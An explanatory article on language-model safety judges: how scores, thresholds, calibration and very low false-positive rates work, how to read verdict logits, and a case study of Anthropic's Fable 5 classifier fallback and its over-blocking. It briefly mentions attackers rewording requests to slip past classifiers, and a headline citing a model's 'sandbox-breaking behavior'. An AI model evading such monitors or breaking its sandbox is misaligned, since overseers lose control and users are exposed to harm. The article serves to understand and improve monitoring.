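# Scores, calibration and very low false-positive rates in language-model safety judges

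## What do a safety judge's score, threshold and error rates mean?

A safety judge is a model that checks whether a text breaks a safety policy, a written list of what an operator forbids, such as help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Companies that run chatbots use one judge to check the user's prompt before the main language model answers it, and another, often the same judge with different instructions, to check the answer before the user sees it. When a judge finds a violation, it flags the text, and the operator decides whether the flag triggers a refusal, a human review, a check by a slower system, or only a log entry.

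Every judge flags some harmless text and misses some harmful text. An operator can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. How finely the operator can adjust this trade-off depends on what the judge returns.

### What each kind of judge returns

A fast classifier runs the text through a model once and returns numbers without generating any text. OpenAI's moderation endpoint for developers, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence. A higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in the category. The endpoint also returns a yes-or-no field for developers who don't want to choose their own threshold. LeanGuard, the small judge introduced in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), is another fast classifier.

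A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as a word. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for many later ones. Its input contains the policy, the conversation and instructions to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on a second line. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next, and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that the probability of the first token can serve as the judge's score.

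A reasoning judge is a generative judge that writes a chain of reasoning before its verdict. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns its reasoning followed by a label, which can be a single 0 or 1 (OpenAI, *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*). GuardReasoner (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is another reasoning judge.

### How a threshold turns a score into a decision

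The operator picks a number, called the threshold, and the system flags every input whose score is at or above it. A judge with several category scores needs either a threshold for each category or a single combined score. When Inan and colleagues compared such services with Llama Guard, they used the largest category score as the score for the whole text.

The table below lists fifteen invented requests, ordered by the score an imaginary judge gave them. Five are harmful and ten are harmless.

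| Score | Request | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Steps for building a pipe bomb | harmful |
| 0.92 | A threatening letter to a former partner | harmful |
| 0.88 | A murder scene for a crime novel | harmless |
| 0.81 | A fake bank email to collect passwords | harmful |
| 0.64 | Ways to buy a gun without a background check | harmful |
| 0.55 | How to kill a frozen computer process | harmless |
| 0.52 | Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix | harmless |
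| 0.37 | A coded request for stolen card numbers | harmful |
| 0.30 | Signs of an overdose, for a nursing exam | harmless |
| 0.22 | The history of chemical weapons treaties | harmless |
| 0.15 | The plot of a war film | harmless |
| 0.09 | The rules of boxing | harmless |
| 0.06 | How to sharpen a kitchen knife | harmless |
| 0.03 | A bread recipe | harmless |
| 0.01 | Help with fractions | harmless |

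At a threshold of 0.5 the system flags the top seven requests, four of them harmful. At 0.9 it flags only the top two. Three measures describe the outcome:

| Measure | Definition | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged harmful inputs ÷ all harmful inputs | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless inputs ÷ all harmless inputs | 3/10 = 30% | 0/10 = 0% |
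| Precision | flagged harmful inputs ÷ all flagged inputs | 4/7 = 57% | 2/2 = 100% |

Papers also call recall the true-positive rate. A threshold's operating point is the pair of false-positive rate and recall it produces. This judge has one operating point at (30%, 80%) and another at (0%, 40%). The stricter threshold no longer flags the novelist or the person with the frozen computer, but it misses the fake bank email.

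Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful, because it combines harmful and harmless inputs in one fraction. In the table, prevalence is 5 in 15, or 33%. If ten people had sent each harmless request and the harmful ones stayed the same, prevalence would drop to 5 in 105. With the same judge and a threshold of 0.5, recall would still be 80% and the false-positive rate would still be 30%, but the system would flag 30 harmless inputs alongside the 4 harmful ones, and precision would fall from 57% to 12%. Test results usually give recall and false-positive rate because a laboratory can measure both without knowing how common harm will be where the judge is used.

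A generative judge that returns only a verdict word still has an implicit threshold. If it can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and always gives the likelier word, it answers "unsafe" when that word's probability exceeds one half. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) call this greedy classification in *Reasoning's Razor* and treat it as a threshold of 0.5. The operator gets a single operating point and can't lower its false-positive rate using the verdict word alone.

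### The curve of recall against false-positive rate

A judge that returns a score has a series of operating points, which can be traced by lowering the threshold through the scores of the fifteen requests. With a threshold above 0.97, the judge flags nothing, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. As the threshold drops past 0.97 and 0.92, recall rises to 40% with no false positives. At 0.88, the judge also flags the crime novel, which raises the false-positive rate to 10% and leaves recall unchanged. The next two requests are harmful and raise recall to 80%. They are followed by two harmless requests, which raise the false-positive rate to 30%, and then the coded request at 0.37, which raises recall to 100%. The remaining requests are all harmless, so lowering the threshold further only raises the false-positive rate, which eventually reaches 100%.

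These points form a staircase when plotted with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The staircase goes up for each harmful input and right for each harmless one, and is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a judge ranked every harmful input above every harmless one, its curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. If it scored inputs at random, its curve would stay near the diagonal.

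The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the staircase in one number, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The harmful input scores higher in 45 of them, so the AUC is 0.90.

Because the curve moves in steps, the rates at a given threshold have to be found by counting the inputs flagged at that threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked the published rates of a guardrail that compares texts by similarity. The public code had drawn straight lines between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting, which gave a false-positive rate of 50% for one classifier at a threshold of 0.5. Direct counting showed that the classifier flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless inputs, or 1.5%.

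Most operators first decide how many false alarms they can accept, then ask how much harm the judge will still catch. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures this. It is the recall at the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. With a limit of 10%, the threshold for the fifteen requests can drop to 0.64, and recall is 80%. With a limit of 1%, flagging even one of the ten harmless requests is too many, so the threshold has to stay above 0.88 and recall is 40%. Papers write recall at 1% false positives as TPR@FPR=0.01. In Na's description of production use, the operator fixes a small target for the false-positive rate and cares about recall at that target.

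### How a better judge on average can be worse at 1%

Most published comparisons of judges use other measures, such as accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the judge classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Accuracy and F1 are usually calculated at a single default threshold, whereas the area under the curve covers all thresholds. A judge can score highest on all three and still be the wrong choice for an operator with a strict limit on false positives.

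Two hypothetical judges, A and B, each score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. Each judge gives only three different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Judge A, harmful | Judge A, harmless | Judge B, harmful | Judge B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 600 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 45 | 200 | 195 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 950 | 200 | 800 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, judge A catches 900 harmful inputs and flags 50 harmless ones, while judge B catches 800 and flags 200, so A is better on both measures. A 1% limit on false positives allows at most 10 flags per 1,000 harmless inputs. A threshold of 0.6 exceeds that limit for both judges, with A flagging 50 harmless inputs and B flagging 200. Both therefore need a threshold of 0.9, where each flags 5 harmless inputs. At that threshold, B catches 600 harmful inputs and A catches 100.

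| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 92.5% | 80% |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 92.3% | 80% |
| Area under the curve (a tie counts as half) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 10% | 60% |

Judge A can roughly identify harmful inputs, but it gives most of them the same score as 45 harmless ones, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Judge B makes more mistakes overall, but they occur at lower scores, where a strict operator would never set the threshold.

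The area under the curve does not show this because false-positive rates between 0% and 1% can contribute at most one hundredth of the total. For both invented judges, more than half of the area comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where an operator would be flagging most of its harmless traffic.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made the same argument earlier about privacy attacks, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, they compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for any person. The second is useless, but the first is a serious privacy breach for the people it identifies. They recommended reporting recall at a fixed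 low false-positive rate, along with the full curve of recall against false-positive rate on logarithmic axes, which make the low end easier to see. Chegini and colleagues apply the same standard to safety judges.

### Ranking and probability

The discussion so far has used scores only to rank inputs, but their values can also be true probabilities. Scores are calibrated if 80% of all inputs with a score of 0.8 are harmful, and likewise at every other value. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for the judge's confidence in its own verdict, whether that verdict is harmful or safe. Under this definition, a perfectly calibrated judge is right with probability p whenever its confidence is p.

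A judge can rank inputs well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 inputs a score of 0.8, of which 800 are harmful, and another 1,000 a score of 0.2, of which 200 are harmful. This judge is calibrated. Squaring every score turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.2 into 0.04. This preserves the order of the scores, so the curve of recall against false-positive rate doesn't change. A threshold of 0.64 now flags the same 1,000 inputs that a threshold of 0.8 flagged before, with the same recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 20%. But the judge is no longer calibrated, because one in five of the inputs that score 0.04 is harmful, when a calibrated score of 0.04 would mean one in 25.

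A judge can also be calibrated but useless for separating harmful requests from harmless ones. If it gave each of the fifteen requests a score of one third, it would be calibrated on that set, since one third of them are harmful, but any threshold would flag either all of them or none.

The change has to keep different scores different, though, and rounding does not. Rounding the fifteen requests' scores to one decimal place turns both the threatening letter's 0.92 and the crime novel's 0.88 into 0.9. A threshold high enough not to flag the novel now misses the letter as well. Recall with no false positives therefore drops from 40% to 20%, even though rounding errors of this size hardly affect calibration.

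An operator with a fixed limit on false positives needs only the judge's ranking of inputs and a sample of harmless traffic for setting the threshold. Calibration matters when the operator treats the score as a probability. If missing a harmful input is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everything with at least a 10% probability of harm. A threshold of 0.1 does this only if the scores are calibrated for the traffic being judged. If harmless inputs became a hundred times as common in the example of the 2,000 inputs, recall and false-positive rate would stay the same, but the group with a score of 0.8 would hold 800 harmful inputs and 20,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of it would be harmful.

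Outsiders can't easily tell whether a product's scores are probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the endpoint's new scores as calibrated, meaning that they represent the probability of a violation more accurately than before. In the same year, Liu, Huang and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because one cannot simply read their scores as probabilities. The two positions are compatible, since scores can improve without becoming accurate probabilities. An operator that needs probabilities would have to check the scores against labelled examples of its own traffic.

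Engineers also use the word "calibrated" more loosely. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) applies it to a judge's operating point, meaning the rates that a fixed threshold produces, and expressly distinguishes this from probability calibration. OpenAI's documentation uses "recalibration" in much the same sense when it warns that custom policies built on category scores may need it as the company upgrades the underlying model. An upgrade can improve the ranking and still shift the scores, so that an old threshold of 0.5 marks a different operating point, just as it would if every score had been squared.

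## Why do rare harm and heavy traffic demand such low false-positive rates?

In the table of fifteen requests, precision fell from 57% to 12% when harmless requests became ten times as common, though about one request in twenty was still harmful. In ordinary chatbot traffic the share can be one in several thousand, so a judge that does very well in laboratory tests can be wrong almost every time it flags a request.

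### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives N messages a day. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The traffic contains pN harmful messages, and the judge flags rpN of them. It also contains (1 − p)N harmless messages, and the judge flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is therefore rpN / (rpN + f(1 − p)N). N cancels, which leaves:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

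Take a service with 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a judge with a recall of 80%. The day's traffic contains 1,000 harmful messages and the judge catches 800 of them. The number of false alarms depends on f:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Harmful messages caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 800 | 7% |
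| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 44% |
| 1 in 112,000 | 89 | 800 | 90% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for f. The highest false-positive rate that still gives a target precision q is f = pr(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)), which is about 0.0000089 for q = 0.9. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the judge can raise no more than 89 false alarms among nearly 10 million harmless messages. Confirming such a rate would take a sample of several hundred thousand harmless messages.

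Raising recall barely improves precision. If the judge caught all 1,000 harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. Recall can't go above 100%, so any larger gain has to come from lowering the false-positive rate, which can fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

Traffic volume determines the review workload, though it doesn't affect precision. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a small service with 1,000 messages a day gets about ten false alarms, which one employee can review quickly. The large service gets about 100,800 flags in total. If each takes two minutes to review, the service needs 420 people working eight-hour shifts. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, eight people could review all the flags.

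Computer-security researchers met this problem earlier, in software that searches system logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network of a few dozen computers that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by two intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on such a system. The "base-rate fallacy" is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the condition is.

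### Benchmarks and real traffic

On a benchmark where half the inputs are harmful, a judge with 80% recall has a precision of 98.8% at a 1% false-positive rate and 89% at a 10% rate. A reader could not tell from these results alone that, in the example's traffic, only one flag in 126 would be correct at the first operating point and one in 1,250 at the second.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In that traffic, the judge with a 1% false-positive rate classifies 99.0% of messages correctly, while a judge that never flags anything scores 99.99%. Chegini and colleagues add that the curve of recall against false-positive rate can look too good when harmless inputs dominate, and they cite earlier work that recommends plotting precision against recall. That plot can also look too good if half the test set is harmful. It is safer to put the recall and false-positive rate from the test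 into the formula with the service's own prevalence.

Few companies publish that prevalence, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of mental-health concern appear in ChatGPT traffic. The table adds the precision a judge with 80% recall would have for each.

| Concern | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision at f = 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
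|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.3% | 19% | 71% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3.8% | 29% | 80% |

The estimate for psychosis and mania happens to match the example's rate of 1 in 10,000. Suicidal thoughts are five times as common, so detecting them with 90% precision requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,500.

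These estimates are uncertain for the same reason. An operator who estimates prevalence by counting flags measures pr + (1 − p)f instead of p. If the true prevalence p is 0.05%, recall r is 80% and the false-positive rate f is 0.1%, the judge would flag 0.14% of messages, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. It explains the difficulty using a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same example Axelsson used.

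A second measurement shows how test sets end up with a larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, started from 21,012 different prompts that people had typed into an experimental Taiwanese assistant. Automatic filters selected 930 for labelling, and annotators judged 48 of those unsafe. At least 0.23% of the collection was therefore unsafe, and the true share could be higher because nobody labelled the rest. The finished dataset is 7.18% unsafe because the team also drew on bulletin-board posts and had a language model write 633 more unsafe prompts. A judge with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 86% on the finished dataset and about 15% on the original prompts, if 0.23% of them were unsafe.

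### What a false alarm costs

Whether 15% is tolerable depends on what happens to the 85% of flagged messages that are harmless. If the service refuses to answer them, the refusals are a nuisance, but users can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the service in the example would refuse about 10,000 harmless messages a day, or one in every thousand.

Human review protects users from the judge's mistakes but uses reviewers' time and, more seriously, their attention. Axelsson found no experiments on how false alarms affect operators in intrusion detection, and turned to studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A review queue with 7% precision may therefore catch less harm than its recall implies, because reviewers get used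 to clicking "harmless".

Closing an account is much harsher. The user loses past conversations and perhaps a tool needed for work, and can't get them back by rephrasing the message. If the service in the example closed an account every time the judge flagged a message, it would wrongly close about 32,000 accounts a year, even with the judge that has 90% precision. A single flagged message isn't a good enough reason for a ban at any realistic false-positive rate.

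A flag can have a mild effect, such as changing which model answers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sends parts of conversations showing acute distress to models better suited to them. A user flagged by mistake still gets an answer and may not mind.

### The Claude Fable 5 fallback

Anthropic began switching between models on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Separate classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

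That 5% is a share of sessions, which can contain many messages, and it includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. Still, if the actual false-positive rate were close to 5% and one session in 1,000 involved real misuse, at least 98% of the switches would affect people who meant no harm.

For some of those people, the classifier was correctly applying Anthropic's policy. Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model at launch, so a student's harmless question about cells could still fall under the policy. Users did not distinguish these cases from classifier errors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised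 the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic took the model offline on June 12 and brought it back on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports complaints after the relaunch that the filters blocked many software tasks.

Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much milder it is to switch a user to a weaker model than to refuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. It also reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards handed to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. The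 two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a user with a science question would plainly prefer the weaker model to no answer. A guide from Anthropic explains that developers who use Fable 5 through the company's programming interface have to set up the switch themselves. If they don't, a false alarm results in a refusal.

False positives also do more harm when the intervention is secret. Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologized and made the intervention visible (Willison, 2026). A user who knows the system has intervened can rephrase the request or try another product, but one who doesn't know may act on the worse answer.

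Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards several times. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a cut of about 85% in biology-related switches in August. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These are large improvements, but each is relative to an earlier version, so an outsider cannot tell from them what share of harmless messages the classifiers flag.

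### Long conversations and repeat users

A per-message false-positive rate understates how likely a regular user is to encounter a false alarm. If a judge with false-positive rate f checks n harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that chance is 39% for a conversation of 50 messages and 63% for one of 100. At 0.1%, it is still nearly 10% for a conversation of 100 messages.

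Agents make the problem of false positives worse because they read so much. Anthropic tells users that the classifiers in its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, review everything the model reads, including the user's message, files, web search results and stored memory. If a programming session involved 500 separate checks, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would interrupt 39% of harmless sessions.

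Real errors are correlated, though. A judge that wrongly flags one question about viruses will probably wrongly flag the next, so false positives occur in fewer conversations than the formula predicts and repeatedly affect the same people. A service can therefore have a low average false-positive rate and still hardly work for microbiologists.

An operator also has more evidence when an account sends many messages. Suppose a million accounts each send 100 messages a month. One hundred of the accounts belong to misusers, who each send 10 harmful messages. The judge has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, as before. If the operator acted on an account's first flag, it would act against about 634,000 harmless accounts. If it waited for eight flags, it would still catch about 82 of the 100 misusers, and only about 8 harmless accounts would reach eight flags by chance. Precision would be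 91%, even though nearly all of the judge's individual flags would be wrong.

This result again assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If 1,000 of the harmless accounts belonged to nurses, security researchers and others whose work resembles misuse, and the judge flagged 10% of their messages instead of 1%, about 794 of them would also reach eight flags, and precision would fall to 9%. An operator that bans accounts by counting flags therefore needs to know who its unusual but legitimate users are. This is one argument for verification programmes and for the account trust signals that Anthropic is adding to its decisions about Opus.

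*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal in networks where hackers are a tiny share of users. Waiting lets the misuser continue in the meantime, but some harm is visible only over time. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests.

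### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

So far the argument has favoured strict thresholds. For the worst harms it can go the other way. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a harmful input and C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one. If an input has probability q of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper whenever

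q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is the 10% mentioned earlier. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the operator should flag anything with a probability of harm above about 1 in 10,000.

An operator without calibrated probabilities can apply the same rule to measured operating points by choosing the one that minimizes p(1 − r) × C_miss + (1 − p)f × C_false. The next table shows this calculation for a hypothetical judge on the 10 million daily messages, with C_false set to 1.

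| Operating point | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 10 | If a miss = 100 | If a miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.01%, recall 50% | 500 | 1,000 | **6,000** | 51,000 | 501,000 |
| f = 0.1%, recall 65% | 350 | 10,000 | 13,500 | **45,000** | 360,000 |
| f = 1%, recall 80% | 200 | 100,000 | 102,000 | 120,000 | **300,000** |

Loosening the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 150 more harmful messages and adds 90,000 false alarms. That is worth doing if missing one harmful message is worse than raising 600 false alarms, even though only 0.8% of the messages flagged at the looser setting are harmful.

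C_false depends on the type of intervention. Suppose one message in 100 million is a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. With 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the judge raises 1.25 million false alarms for each attempt it catches. If each false alarm switches a harmless user to a weaker model, at a cost equivalent to ten cents, each catch costs $125,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of an epidemic. If every flag instead closed an account, at a cost of $1,000 to its owner, each catch would cost $1.25 billion.

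Anthropic defends its broad biology safeguards on these lines. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and because holding Fable 5 back until the classifier improved would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In cybersecurity, it sets its classifiers to fire on requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The margin also limits what attackers gain by rewording requests until the classifier lets them through, a benefit that the expected-cost rule leaves out. With a wide margin, a small success gets them only as far as requests that were probably harmless anyway.

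The argument's weakness is that nobody knows its inputs well. Estimates of how often people try to cause a catastrophe, and of how much harm one would do, can differ by a factor of a thousand, and a high enough estimate will justify any number of false alarms. It is also easy to underestimate the harm of a false alarm when it affects vaccine researchers or engineers who repair vulnerable software.

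C_miss should also include only the harm that the intervention would have prevented. For example, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier of July 2026 after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and their report led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which receives Fable 5's flagged requests. The new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Judged only by the harm it prevents, the classifier does not justify those extra false alarms. But Anthropic also had to consider the export controls, which had led it to take Fable 5 offline for every user.

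## How is a score read from a judge that answers in words?

To reach a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, an operator needs a score with many distinct values, so that they can set a threshold just above the scores of nearly all harmless traffic. A generative judge writes only a verdict word, but an operator with access to the token probabilities for that verdict can compute such a score from them.

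### From logits to a score

The number that a language model computes for each possible next token is the token's logit. A higher logit means a likelier token. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, an operation called softmax. For a judge that gives its verdict at once, reading a score takes four steps:

1. Fix the answer format, so that the verdict is always one of two known words in a known place.
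2. Give the model the policy, the text to judge and whatever comes before the verdict in its answer, and stop there.
3. Read the logits of the two verdict words at that position.
4. Apply softmax to those two logits alone, ignoring all other tokens.

The last step is called renormalisation, because it rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe":

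score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Liu and colleagues scored nine guard models this way in their study of calibration. The verdict words vary by model and can also be "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no".

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by eᵘ gives 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s)), which is the sigmoid function of the difference u − s. Suppose the judge gives "unsafe" a logit of 14.2 and "safe" a logit of 12.7. The difference is 1.5, and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.223) = 0.82. Logits of 3.5 and 2.0 would give the same score, because the score depends only on the difference. When the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5, which is the implicit threshold when a judge always writes the more likely word.

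The procedure takes one pass through the model and generates no text, so it uses about as much compute as a fast classifier of the same size. A reasoning judge has to write its reasoning before the score is read, which changes what the score measures.

### Reading the right tokens

The formula returns a number between 0 and 1 even when the logits come from the wrong position. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026), a study of two guard models, describes this mistake. One of the guards writes two newlines before its verdict, so the verdict words have almost no probability at the first position. Reading the logits there gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. If "unsafe" has a probability of one in a billion and "safe" three in a billion, renormalising still produces an ordinary-looking score of 0.25. The study therefore reports the total probability of the two words at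 the position it reads, averaged over each run, and treats anything well below 1 as a formatting failure.

Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split a verdict word into pieces. If a tokenizer cuts "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the operator has to multiply the probability of "un" by the probability that "safe" follows it, which takes a second pass. Reading "un" alone works only if no other likely answer begins with those letters. Choosing verdict words that are single tokens is simpler. Inan and colleagues note that "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, used the letters U and S after checking that each was one token in all seven of their models.

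Capitals and spaces also affect the score, because "unsafe", "Unsafe" and "unsafe" with a space in front are usually three different tokens. Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, "Unsafe" 0.25 and "safe" 0.40. Using only the lower-case words gives a score of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, while counting both spellings of "unsafe" gives 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58. *Unread or Unenforced* found that a space before the verdict has to be part of the label, because the tokenizer stores the space inside the word's token. An operator who puts the space at the end of the supplied text instead will look up the wrong token.

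A model that hasn't been trained as a judge may not use the verdict words at all. Before Meta fine-tuned Llama2-7b into Llama Guard, the model produced only malformed answers on the ToxicChat benchmark, and Inan and colleagues recorded its result as zero. Earlier work cited by Weng and colleagues found that even a model that follows the format can write a different verdict from the one its first-token probabilities favour. An operator can check for this by having the judge write out its answers on a sample and comparing them with the scores.

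### Why log-odds are safer than probabilities

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For the two-word score, p / (1 − p) equals eᵘ / eˢ, so the log-odds are simply u − s. They rank inputs in exactly the same order as the probability does. The difference lies in what survives when a computer stores the number, as four invented inputs show:

| Input | Log-odds | Probability | Rounded to four decimals |
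|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 0.999999985 | 1.0000 |
| Harmful | 14 | 0.99999917 | 1.0000 |
| Harmless | 11 | 0.99998 | 1.0000 |
| Harmless | 3 | 0.953 | 0.9526 |

A log-odds threshold of 14 flags both harmful inputs and neither harmless one. The rounded probabilities of the first three inputs tie at the top of the scale, where an operator with a strict limit on false positives needs to put the threshold.

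Scores can also be rounded unintentionally. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid of any difference above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. In double precision, the limit is about 37. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no value between 0.996 and 1, so a probability stored in that format rounds to 1 once the log-odds exceed about 6.

Taking log-odds afterwards can't recover the precision lost to rounding, so the operator should subtract the logits directly, without computing the probability. The logits also need enough precision. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of one eighth, so different inputs can end up with the same logit difference.

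### When the interface returns only part of the answer

Anyone who runs an open model can read every logit. Hosted models usually return less than this, often the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the few most likely tokens. If both verdict words are among those tokens, the log-probability of "unsafe" minus that of "safe" equals the logit difference u − s, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum.

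When the judge is very confident, the less likely verdict may be missing from the list of returned tokens. Suppose an interface returns five tokens, with "unsafe" at a log-probability of almost 0 and the fifth token at −13.8. If "safe" is missing, its log-probability is at most −13.8, so the log-odds of "unsafe" are at least about 13.8. Using this lower bound as the score makes the score depend on an irrelevant token. Another input's fifth token might be at −12.1, which would give a score of 12.1, and the two scores would differ only because of that token. A missing "unsafe" matters less because it affects inputs that a strict threshold would never flag.

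In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often this happens. Their judges check whether a candidate record for an AI agent's memory is supported by the agent's past conversations. The score comes from two verdict words, as a safety judge's does. Liu and Zhao requested the 100 most likely tokens and rejected the request if the server could not supply that many. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, 84–99% of the scores were still at the floor of the window, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gave graded scores.

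To see whether the floor had distorted the results, Liu and Zhao recovered the exact probability of the losing word for 120 of Gemma's judgements and 33 of Qwen's. The median was one in 10 billion, and the maximum about four in a billion. The exact values changed no Gemma decisions and one Qwen decision, which had been almost a tie. They concluded that Gemma's near-binary verdicts came from the model, not the truncated list.

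The audit tested whether the likelier word stayed the likelier word, which is a threshold of 0.5. The exact probabilities correspond to log-odds of about 19 at the lowest and 23 at the median, so the floor hid real differences between inputs. An operator with a 1% limit would need to know whether those differences separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, which is still unknown. Liu and Zhao did not try to tune a threshold for Gemma and used the likelier word.

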